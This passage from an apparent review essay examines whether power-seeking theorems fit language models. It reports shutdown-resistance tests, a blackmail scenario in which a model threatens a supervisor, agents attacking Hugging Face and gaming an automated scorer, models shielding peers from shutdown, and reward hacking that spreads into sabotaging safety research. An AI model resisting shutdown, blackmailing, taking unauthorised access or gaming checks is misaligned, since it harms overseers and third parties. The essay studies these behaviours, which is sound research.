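The shifts were greatest on the questions that matter most to safety researchers. For a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of an AI system above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for a video script and in none for the other three contexts. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least. Greater capability may therefore make choices more consistent within one context but not across contexts, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

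Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in what the model prefers from changes in what it thinks the user expects. A person writing a Reddit post on behalf of someone else might also choose differently from how they would vote. On the persona view, we should largely expect such differences, because each kind of document calls for a different kind of author.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a model's behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it. Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied it to small language models that had gone through RLHF to make them less toxic. The reward functions they recovered predicted human preferences with up to about 80% accuracy, so the effect of the training was recognisable in the models' behaviour. They also found that more than one reward function could explain the same behaviour, which is the same problem as with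 the training-compatible goal set.

### When models pursue the score

In these studies, models mostly choose between sentences. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides evidence about what models do when they can get a reward by cheating. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on coding tests and trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to sabotage research on AI safety and to cooperate with people who had harmful aims. RLHF on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

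If the model had learned only to want high scores, it would have had no reason to sabotage research where no score was at stake. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's persona became more like that of someone who cheats when they aren't supposed to, and such a person is more likely to be untrustworthy in other ways. Amodei describes the model as acting on the idea that it must be a bad person. The remedy supports this explanation. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated and still got the reward, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same reward can therefore produce different goals, depending on what the rewarded behaviour implies about the model's character.

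An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 looks much more like the pursuit of a score. The company was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

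In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to get the answers. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, the agents had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained this way, and they spent several days working together on ways to make it accept them. They rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people.

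This is strong evidence that models can pursue scores over long periods, at other people's expense and against the obvious wishes of those who set the task. It is less clear that each agent wanted only its own score, because some agents that thought their own attempts were spoilt took risks to help the rest. The test also required agents to attack software, and a large share of its tasks seem to have been impossible to complete as intended, so it encouraged this behaviour more than most work would. The investigators had more than a thousand full transcripts, but they could not question the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it.

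### How far do these goals resemble the theorems' goals?

An agent in the original theorems has one reward function that never changes. Language models come closest to this in their broad rankings of outcomes. In every context Trhlik and colleagues tried, models ranked things like nuclear war and a sum of money in roughly the same order. Marks and colleagues also found a preference that persisted outside the Assistant's own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin would decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked, and let the model finish the message. In one example, 88% of the time it wrote the result that led to the task it liked, and 1% of the time it wrote the other result. The pretrained network behind it showed no such bias. On finer questions, such as how many deaths outweigh a change to an AI system, the models don't have the single fixed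 set of values that the theorems assume.

The theorems also assume goals about outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models have such goals with 20 small scenarios in which one situation was more likely than another to lead to a good result. Larger models tended to value each situation according to its likely outcomes, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the stated probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. The agents at OpenAI pursued a result for days. But developers also train models how to act, and much of what the Assistant has learned, such as refusing certain requests, resembles the action-dependent goals for which Turner's majority in favor of power-seeking disappears.

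It is harder to judge whether models always want more of something. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, often described how a model valued N units of a good. Such a curve never levels off, but each doubling of N adds only the same amount of value. An agent with these values would be wary of risky bids for power. It would refuse an even chance of losing nine-tenths of what it had unless the other outcome multiplied its holdings at least tenfold. Scores on checkable tasks have a maximum, but this didn't limit the agents at OpenAI, because an agent that already has an answer can always try to become more certain that the scorer will accept it.

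GPT-4o's answers about money also put a good deal of weight on the distant future. It discounted hyperbolically, meaning the value of a delayed reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Someone who discounts this way and values a dollar next month at 91 cents would still value a dollar in five years at 14 cents. With the constant discount rate used in the theorems, the dollar in five years would be worth only a third of a cent. People discount hyperbolically too, so the model may only have been answering as people do.

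In the theorems, the agent cares how it reaches a state only if the reward function depends on it. Language models do prefer some methods to others in many situations. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models more strongly disfavoured outcomes that gave AI systems coercive power, although models of all sizes moderately favoured other kinds of power. Even in the OpenAI incident, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to deceive people. The second agent had already helped with the attack, so it objected to one method but not to others.

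## Do trained models avoid shutdown and gather resources?

Language models' goals differ in several ways from the goals the theorems assume, but the models might still seek power as the theorems describe. Being shut down early usually makes it harder for an agent to get the result it wants, whatever that result is. If trained models reason this way, they should resist shutdown in many unrelated tasks, even when nobody tells them to protect themselves or to put the task first. They should also stop resisting once staying on no longer helps them get the result.

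Resisting shutdown is poor evidence of a model's own goals if its instructions called for resistance. A model told to finish a job no matter what is following its instructions when it ignores a request to stop. The evidence is also doubtful when a model thinks the request is a trick, since a sensible agent shouldn't quit whenever the word "stop" appears in a file it is reading.

### What current models do when someone asks them to stop

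In the largest recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took records of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. It used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs an agent does by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). Combining these tasks with seven models, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator.

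Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a version without the signature check, so the request was plain text from an unknown source. In a third version, they planted stop requests in the data an agent read during its task, where the right response was to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, request checkable | Failed to stop, request not checkable | Stopped for a planted request |
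|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first and last columns suggest that Anthropic's Fable 5 was being careful about who was asking, which may explain why it looks fairly resistant in the middle column. Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent obedience is less reassuring because almost anyone could have stopped it. Qwen's behavior is harder to excuse, because it often called genuine requests suspicious and seldom used the check that would have shown they were genuine.

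Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, because some models confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases make up 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat. They occurred in about 0.9% of all tests on SWE-chat, 0.2% on SWE-bench and 0.4% on Terminal-Bench. A few may be mistakes, because in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but picked the option to postpone.

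The reasons models gave were mostly about the work. On SWE-chat, models wrote that the task had priority in about a quarter of the failures. Kimi K3, ordered to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In all three collections, failures were rarest when models were told that the task had been cancelled. On SWE-chat, the rate was then 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a bare order to stop. This is consistent with models carrying on for the sake of the task, since a cancelled task is no longer wanted. But the rate was also low, at 0.4%, when the order to halt was given in the name of a human overseer and the task was still open, so authority matters too.

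Models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. The failure rate on SWE-chat was between the rates on the two benchmarks, so there is no obvious sign that good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although the three set-ups differ in other ways.

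An overall failure rate of about 2% is far too low to indicate a general tendency to resist, but the test is narrow. All 150 tasks involve software. The researchers blocked any commands the models issued, so a model could ignore a request but not disable the means of shutting it down. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would also pass. The goals came from the task the model was given, and Biyani and colleagues say that goals learned in training might produce more resistance.

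In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for a wider range of instrumental behaviour in realistic, low-stakes computer tasks, where breaking an instruction would help the agent get something done. They varied how clear the instructions were, how useful the violation would be and whether the agent could do the task honestly. Across ten models and 1,680 runs, most of the models occasionally broke instructions. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the violations, and three tasks for 84.9%. If nearly any goal led nearly any capable agent to behave this way, the violations should be spread more evenly across models and tasks.

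### Palisade's maths quiz

An experiment that Palisade Research began in 2025 produced much higher rates. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

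In that version, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when it was also told that the instruction applied even if the work was unfinished. It fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

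*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 trials and that the highest rate of shutdown resistance, despite explicit instructions not to interfere, was 97%. That figure presumably comes from another version of the test. Palisade varied the wording of the instruction and whether it appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Palisade also tested a robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). The same paper argues that the large differences between companies' models point to particular training choices rather than something inherent in language models. If so, the differences are also evidence against reading the results as a consequence of having goals at all.

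Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, rebuilt the quiz in 2025 to find out why models resisted. They used a stricter standard that counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When told in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. In the runs that still failed, its written reasoning returned to the unfinished quiz, and in 89% of them the reasoning included the idea that dealing with the shutdown message might be the real puzzle.

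They then rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown came before everything else and to explain how to do it. Compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. Finally, they went back to the original wording but moved the shutdown request to after the quiz. All three models complied every time.

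Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had unclear instructions about two conflicting demands, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a wish to survive. Palisade replied that it had never claimed to find such a wish, and it too thought the models were mainly trying to finish the task. It pointed out that its own clearest instructions had not eliminated shutdown resistance in every model, and that with enough searching one can find a prompt to remove almost any single behaviour. Palisade had not needed a long search to find the resistance, which it came across on about its second attempt.

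So the two sides agree about most of the facts, but they leave open whether avoiding shutdown to finish a quiz is the behaviour people were worried about. In one sense it obviously is, because finishing the quiz is a goal, shutdown would prevent it, and some models avoided shutdown for that reason. Omohundro's chess robot likewise has no reason to stay on except to play chess. A model that concluded in each new task that it needed to stay on would be a problem even if it had no lasting attachment to its own existence.

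But a plain English sentence was enough to overcome the resistance. That is easy to explain if the models aim to finish the quiz but give priority to clear orders. When a goal comes from the instructions, the instructions can also limit it, but they might not be able to limit a goal fixed in training. This matters for the theorems because prompts make language models retargetable in a way that Turner and Tadepalli's game-playing agents are not. Changing the instructions redirects a trained model without retraining it. One can then ask how many of the possible instructions would make the model resist shutdown. As with reward functions, the number could be large even if the instructions people actually write rarely lead to resistance.

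Thorstad accepts that the quiz shows resistance in some models and situations. He denies that it supports a forecast of catastrophe, because nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, the quiz is a single task, and the persistent resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. The newer tests partly address his complaint about relying on a single task, and they mostly support his caution. But a small amount of resistance remains in them even when requests are clear and verified.

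### Blackmail with and without a goal

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to a part of Anthropic's account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer tested showed some willingness to take similarly harmful actions when they met obstacles to their goals. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

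Some versions gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, so blackmail could naturally be explained as a means to that goal. Another version gave it no explicit goal and no such conflict. Most models still resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement by a better-performing model with the same aims.

The models' resistance supports the theorems' forecast less clearly than it first appears to, even though they had no assigned task that could explain it. An agent that cared only about results should welcome a successor that shares its goals and is better at achieving them. It would have an instrumental reason to survive only if it doubted that the successor fit this description. Some models did doubt it, writing that they couldn't verify the new system's priorities. Others reasoned that because they had served the company well, removing them must be bad for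 it, or simply declared self-preservation critical. Anthropic's researchers thought the resistance probably came from a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a deadline, a secret and a villain, and a model trained on many stories can predict what usually happens next. Explicit instructions against this kind of conduct didn't stop it completely, so unclear instructions can't fully explain it, though they can explain nearly all of the behavior in the quiz.

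*Existential Indifference* describes a test without a dramatic scenario, designed by Migliarini and colleagues in 2026. A model has to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. In one version it plays the deployed system, and in the other it plays the proposed replacement. The model shows a bias if it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement. This comes closer to isolating a preference for continuing to exist, but it can't show whether that preference follows from some further goal or from imitating the way people argue about their own jobs.

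Models also protect each other. AOinform (2026), citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford asked agents to supervise another AI system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to hinder the shutdown in 38.3% of cases. One compared shutdown to murder if the other system would lose its memory or identity. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found similar behaviour and suggested that models may be reproducing a human reluctance to see others harmed. Protecting another system can help an agent achieve its own goals, but the theorems about an agent's own shutdown give no reason to expect it. An agent that has learned from human writing how people talk about death might well do it.

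### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

If the usual argument for power-seeking is right, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results should increase it. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained by RLHF. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another model judges whether each answer displays the behaviour. The models also differ in size, data and much else besides the kind of training, which weakens the comparison.

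Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026) avoid it by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The researchers gave sixteen of these copies the same 76 scenarios.

| Stage of training | Scenarios with instrumental answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating sample answers | 19 | 25.0% |
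| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning first raised the rate, then brought it down to less than half its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last. The smaller model's biggest increase from one stage to the next came from training on preferences. Perez and colleagues (2023), cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), similarly found that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more RLHF.

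The exact percentages are not very reliable. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final model's answers but on only 55% at the peak, which is little better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning on hard problems tends to make models reason for longer, so later copies may sometimes have reached the cap before proposing anything objectionable.

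The benchmark's scenarios are designed to elicit instrumental behaviour. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which tests how far a short addition to the prompt can raise or lower the rate of this behaviour, counts a response as instrumental even if it only proposes or endorses such a strategy. This limits what the benchmark can measure, because a model can describe how a trapped AI might copy itself without being inclined to do so. OLMo-3's reinforcement learning also consisted largely of problems with checkable answers, and a model solving an equation has little use for extra computers. The result is evidence against the idea that rewarding success always makes a model more inclined to seek power, but we can't infer much from it about training on projects that last for days, where resources would help.

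There is less evidence about gathering resources. InstrumentalEval covers break-ins and self-copying, but mostly by having models write about them rather than do them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did take access that nobody had given them, in order to learn about a particular scoring system. Nothing in that episode suggests a general habit of acquiring power for later use.

### Which explanation would vindicate the theorems?

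Unclear instructions explain most of the resistance in the quiz, and uncertainty about the sender explains much of the resistance in the tests with unverified requests. Neither cause is related to the theorems. Imitation of human text is the best explanation for models defending one another, and it plausibly explains part of the blackmail results. Such imitation would be a reason to worry about shutdown, but it depends on what people have written, not on the mathematics of goals.

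Two explanations remain for models that understand a genuine request and continue anyway. A model may reason that it can't finish if it stops, or training may have left it with a habit of continuing until the work is done. These are hard to tell apart from the outside. One detail of Biyani and colleagues' results fits the habit explanation rather well. About half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no justification, and in most of the benchmark failures the model issued its next command. The models may have reasoned without stating it, but this looks more like habit than a plan to survive.

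Only the first of the two would support the theorems, and it would support their mechanism more than their count of reward functions. It would show that models take into account how shutdown would affect whatever they are trying to do, as an optimal policy does, but not that their goals are spread over an orbit. The goals in these experiments can also be completed. Once Gemini had handed in its answers, it let itself be shut down every time, whereas under most reward functions in the theorems, some later state is still better than being off.

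An experiment could separate these two explanations by telling a model that another agent will complete the task equally well if it stops. A model that resists shutdown to get the task done would then have no reason to resist, while one with a habit of finishing would probably keep working. Repeating this with many unrelated goals, including some that researchers had trained into the model, would come much closer to testing the forecast than another version of the quiz.

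### Good behaviour or limited ability?

A model may also comply because resisting wouldn't work. In Tarsney's calculation, a bid for power was worth making only if it was likely enough to succeed. If an agent had strong reasons to avoid shutdown but no realistic way to do so, it would do best to cooperate, especially if resistance would lead its developers to retrain it.

The case that current systems are safe relies partly on this kind of weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its section on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and lists among the section's limitations that those abilities may be greater than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR, an outside organization, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,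 published in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

If models comply partly because they are weak, low rates of shutdown resistance in 2026 are weaker evidence about their goals than they seem. A model needs no special ability to ignore a request to stop fixing a software fault, so the tests are some evidence of how models treat ordinary tasks. They are much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it could keep control permanently and knew it.

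## What do the authors of the theorems now think of them?

Alexander Turner stopped treating his theorems as a guide to real AI systems before most of these shutdown experiments took place, though he has not retracted the mathematics. In 2022 he argued that the reward function used in training isn't the trained system's goal, and in 2024 that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which ones training produces.

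He already had some doubts in September 2021, when he said on AXRP that maximising an objective was an "unnatural or improper frame" for building AI systems with the properties people want. But he based those doubts on the theorems, which describe an agent that compares every outcome it could bring about and picks the best. He later admitted that he still believed at the time that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward.

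### What a reward does to a network

He rejected that belief in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay's argument rests on how common training methods use the reward. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the network gives each possible action a probability, the program picks an action a in state s at random according to those probabilities, and the environment returns a reward R. The program then changes the network's parameters θ by

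Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and the learning rate, α, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a robot can put a piece of trash in the bin or leave it, and its network has a single parameter z. The probability that it bins the trash is 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 50% when z is 0. If it bins the trash, the gradient is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 moves z to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 moves z to 1 and the probability to 73%. Doubling the learning rate and keeping the reward at 1 would have the same effect.

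The reward therefore multiplies the size of the update. PPO, a later method often used for language models, instead multiplies by the advantage, which is roughly how much better things went than predicted. A fully predicted reward then changes almost nothing. Neither method has to give the network a representation of reward or a desire for more of it. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". After training, z holds a tendency to bin trash.

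Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash away. The robot eventually learns what the button does. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button itself. Training has strengthened whatever led the robot to put trash in the bin, such as recognising trash and grasping it, and thoughts about the button played no part in putting the trash away.

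A robot that cares about trash even has a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, so it would put away less trash. Turner says that most goals would give an agent this reason, "by instrumental convergence", so the essay that undermined his theorems relies on the idea behind them. In a footnote to the copy on Turner's website, Quintin Pope says the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. The essay is an argument against one motive for seizing control, and it doesn't rule out others.

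Turner agrees with the common reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but says it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a red object, training selects equally for wanting reward and for wanting to reach red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people care more about other things.

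### Systems that plan

Turner's critics prefer to say that training pushes expected reward up, and the update formula supports that description too. Averaged over the actions the network might take, the update points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. If binning the trash earns 1 and leaving it earns 0, the expected reward is p, the probability of binning. Its slope as z changes is p(1 − p), which is also the average update. Turner's claim is compatible with this description because it is about what the finished system pursues.

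One critic found little comfort in this, arguing that if perfect training would make an AI system dangerous, it would be strange for flaws in training to make it safe while leaving it highly capable. The critic compared this to hoping a rocket will reach the moon because the equations left out some errors. This objection is a good reason not to treat Turner's essay as a safety argument, but it doesn't show that trained systems want reward.

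Turner narrowed the essay's claims twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free agent doesn't use a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions.

An agent that does make such predictions can behave very differently. Suppose the trash robot estimates the reward for each plan it considers and carries out the best one. If it predicts a reward of 1 for binning an item and 10 for pressing the button, it will press the button, even if it has never done so. Estimated reward is this robot's target. The post *when is reward ever the optimization target* credits the writer Gwern with arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

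Much of the dispute concerned AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. Critics pointed out that with enough search the program would reach the ends of games and use their true results, so errors in the network's evaluations would stop mattering. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from searching over its network's evaluations rather than over the reward directly, and that those evaluations may respond to things that went along with winning. He accepted that reward would be the target if most of AlphaZero's strength came from direct search.

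AlphaZero can't settle this, because winning and getting the reward always coincide in its games. For other systems, the answer depends on how they evaluate their plans. The objection to Turner succeeds if a system evaluates its plans by predicted reward. But a planning robot that judges them by how much trash ends up in the bin can plan just as well without being a reward optimiser.

### Turner on his own papers

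Turner applied the criticism to his own work in a February 2023 post on TurnTrout about the paper he wrote with Tadepalli. He said the first paper mistakenly treats reward as the agent's target "super strongly", and the second does so less. The distinction is fair because the second paper doesn't have to assume that the agent adopts the reward as its goal.

He had hesitated to share the second paper because he thought it would reinforce misguided worries about systems that maximise a utility function. By then he was much more excited about shard theory, an account of how reinforcement builds values that become active in particular situations. But he still found the theorems "really cool", and he thought the second paper had a chance of applying to realistic agents.

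He also added disclaimers to the first paper and then considered it "at least passable" on this point. Two versions of the abstract by Turner and colleagues differ on the same point. The one in the conference proceedings mentions speculation that agents would seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". The other has "in pursuit of their objectives", which leaves open whether an agent adopts the objective its developers specified.

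In May 2023 he added a harsher note to the early write-up *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the write-up practically irrelevant to alignment and said it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do. He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his 2022 essay.

Another admission concerned optimal policies. Years earlier, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had told Turner that thinking about them at all was misguided. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for StarCraft but was still confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wouldn't take over the world.

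Turner had replied that it is sensible to start with a simplified model, as physicists do when they treat a cow as a sphere. Ngo answered that Turner's model was more like a cow of infinite weight. It seemed to predict that the cow would roll down the hill, he said, but it really predicted that the cow would swallow the hill. Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that his own failure to listen was "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful.

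In the same note, he still saw the theorems as useful, mainly for their interesting implications about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". An agent with such a utility function describes outcomes in its own concepts, assigns values to them, and searches for plans that lead to the ones it values. The February 2023 post similarly says that the results are informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that care about things such as diamonds or paperclips.

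This reading avoids the objection about reward, because the function in the theorem now stands for something inside the agent. It also fits the planning systems that Turner's critics had in mind. But it doesn't change the count of permutations, so someone would still have to show which internal values training tends to produce, and that most of them favour power.

### The 2024 memo

In March 2024 Turner published a memo on TurnTrout that criticised the counting arguments for scheming. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gave his two papers on power-seeking as the reason. He also wrote that the idea of AI systems as reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems.

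The comparison with the scheming arguments is fair if someone uses the theorems to predict what training will produce. Both then rest on an inference from "most of the possibilities are like this" to "training will probably give us one like this". But the first paper acknowledges that some permutations may be more likely than others, so "irrelevant" is a judgement about that use of the theorems rather than about the proofs.

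Turner no longer endorses his post that bounds the probability of power-seeking under a simplicity prior, according to a note from the same year at the top of the post. He still considers its technical explanations correct, but he thinks its speculation is wrong. For example, he says nobody knows that deceptive alignment (roughly, scheming) is "prevalent". He withdrew support from conclusions like the post's claim that the theory was beginning to explain "why alignment is so hard by default", but he did not retract the bound.

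He still saw risks from AI. In September 2024, he added to his post about the second paper that he no longer felt so pessimistic about technical alignment and that most of the remaining risk he saw came from misuse. The memo lists other worries, including people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and the concentration of power in opaque automated systems.

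### Systems trained to be agents

The memo explicitly excludes systems that developers train to be agentic and autonomous. It disputes the idea that scaling up networks, with pretraining and light RLHF, would produce a schemer without anyone training for goals.

This exclusion already mattered in 2024. One reader agreed with the memo's main point but put the chance of scheming in that case nearer 5% than 0.1%. The reader also doubted that "light RLHF" still described the leading models, since their developers were probably also rewarding them for results on tasks such as coding. Another reader asked about training a system on rewards for results for a very long time, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that such training might be a serious mistake. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he replied, adding that it might be broad in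 scope. But it still wasn't obvious to him that disaster would follow by default.

By 2026 this kind of training is common, and developers sell the results as agents. The memo set such systems aside, so its scepticism about accidental schemers offers no reassurance about the most capable systems in use. Its objection to counting still applies, because training a system to pursue goals makes it more likely to have goals but doesn't spread those goals evenly over an orbit.

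In a separate TurnTrout post about terminology, Turner points out that researchers called any trained policy an "agent" as early as 1995, before modern deep learning, so the word is no evidence that a system plans or has goals. He prefers "policy". But he leans towards the view that reinforcement learning ties together abilities from pretraining "into agentic goal pursuit". His evidence includes experiments, which he had only skimmed, suggesting that RLHF increases power-seeking. He also cites the fact that people sometimes pursue goals and their brains seem to use something like reinforcement learning.

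He didn't consider this conclusive, and he didn't think reinforcement learning was much more dangerous than other ways of updating a network. He warned that a model with only pretraining could also seek power. His position is therefore less reassuring about agents than the memo seems without its disclaimers.

### Does reward hacking prove him wrong?

When models began to cheat on coding tasks, people asked Turner whether reward was their target after all. He answered in a later post on TurnTrout about "2025-era" language models that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of making it work. In reward optimisation, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting its value. Turner says researchers have observed almost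 entirely the first kind, but his 2022 essay was about the second.

Turner cites as evidence an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He admits that nobody knows how to test reliably for subtler kinds of reward optimisation. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be seeking reward for its own sake, or it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying the way people write about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

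Turner has withdrawn one argument. In 2022 he reasoned that reward would become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models know the concept from pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He also thinks that models may pick up the idea from human writing that clever AI systems always seek reward, and that developers could easily make a model prioritise reward by telling it to.

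He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Across diverse tasks, a model would have to favour getting more reward over completing the task in more than 70% of clear choices between the two. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and deceiving whatever assigns the reward would count. The behaviour couldn't come from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so.

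The OpenAI agents that spent days trying to get an automated scorer to accept their answers come closer to this than a model that writes in a few expected answers. But the incident doesn't settle Turner's prediction, because the agents were taking a single test rather than being trained on it, and nobody offered them a clear choice between a better score and a properly completed task.

Readers of the post *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* questioned how much the distinction matters. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 really want to "solve the task", but in a sense that includes tampering with the test code and so is closer to the reward than to what people intend. This reader doubted that o3 would overwrite its reward if it could, but thought a stronger form of this tendency could make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons.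 Another saw little practical difference, because a deployed system might have no reward signal to overwrite. A third replied that systems might keep learning after deployment, and that protecting the reward signal would matter more if models wanted the reward itself.

The first reader's point seems more important for power-seeking. A model that wants a checker to accept its work has a reason to gain control over the checker, whether or not it cares about the number the checker produces. Turner's distinction corrects a common mistake about reward but doesn't remove this incentive.

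### Shah and Krakovna

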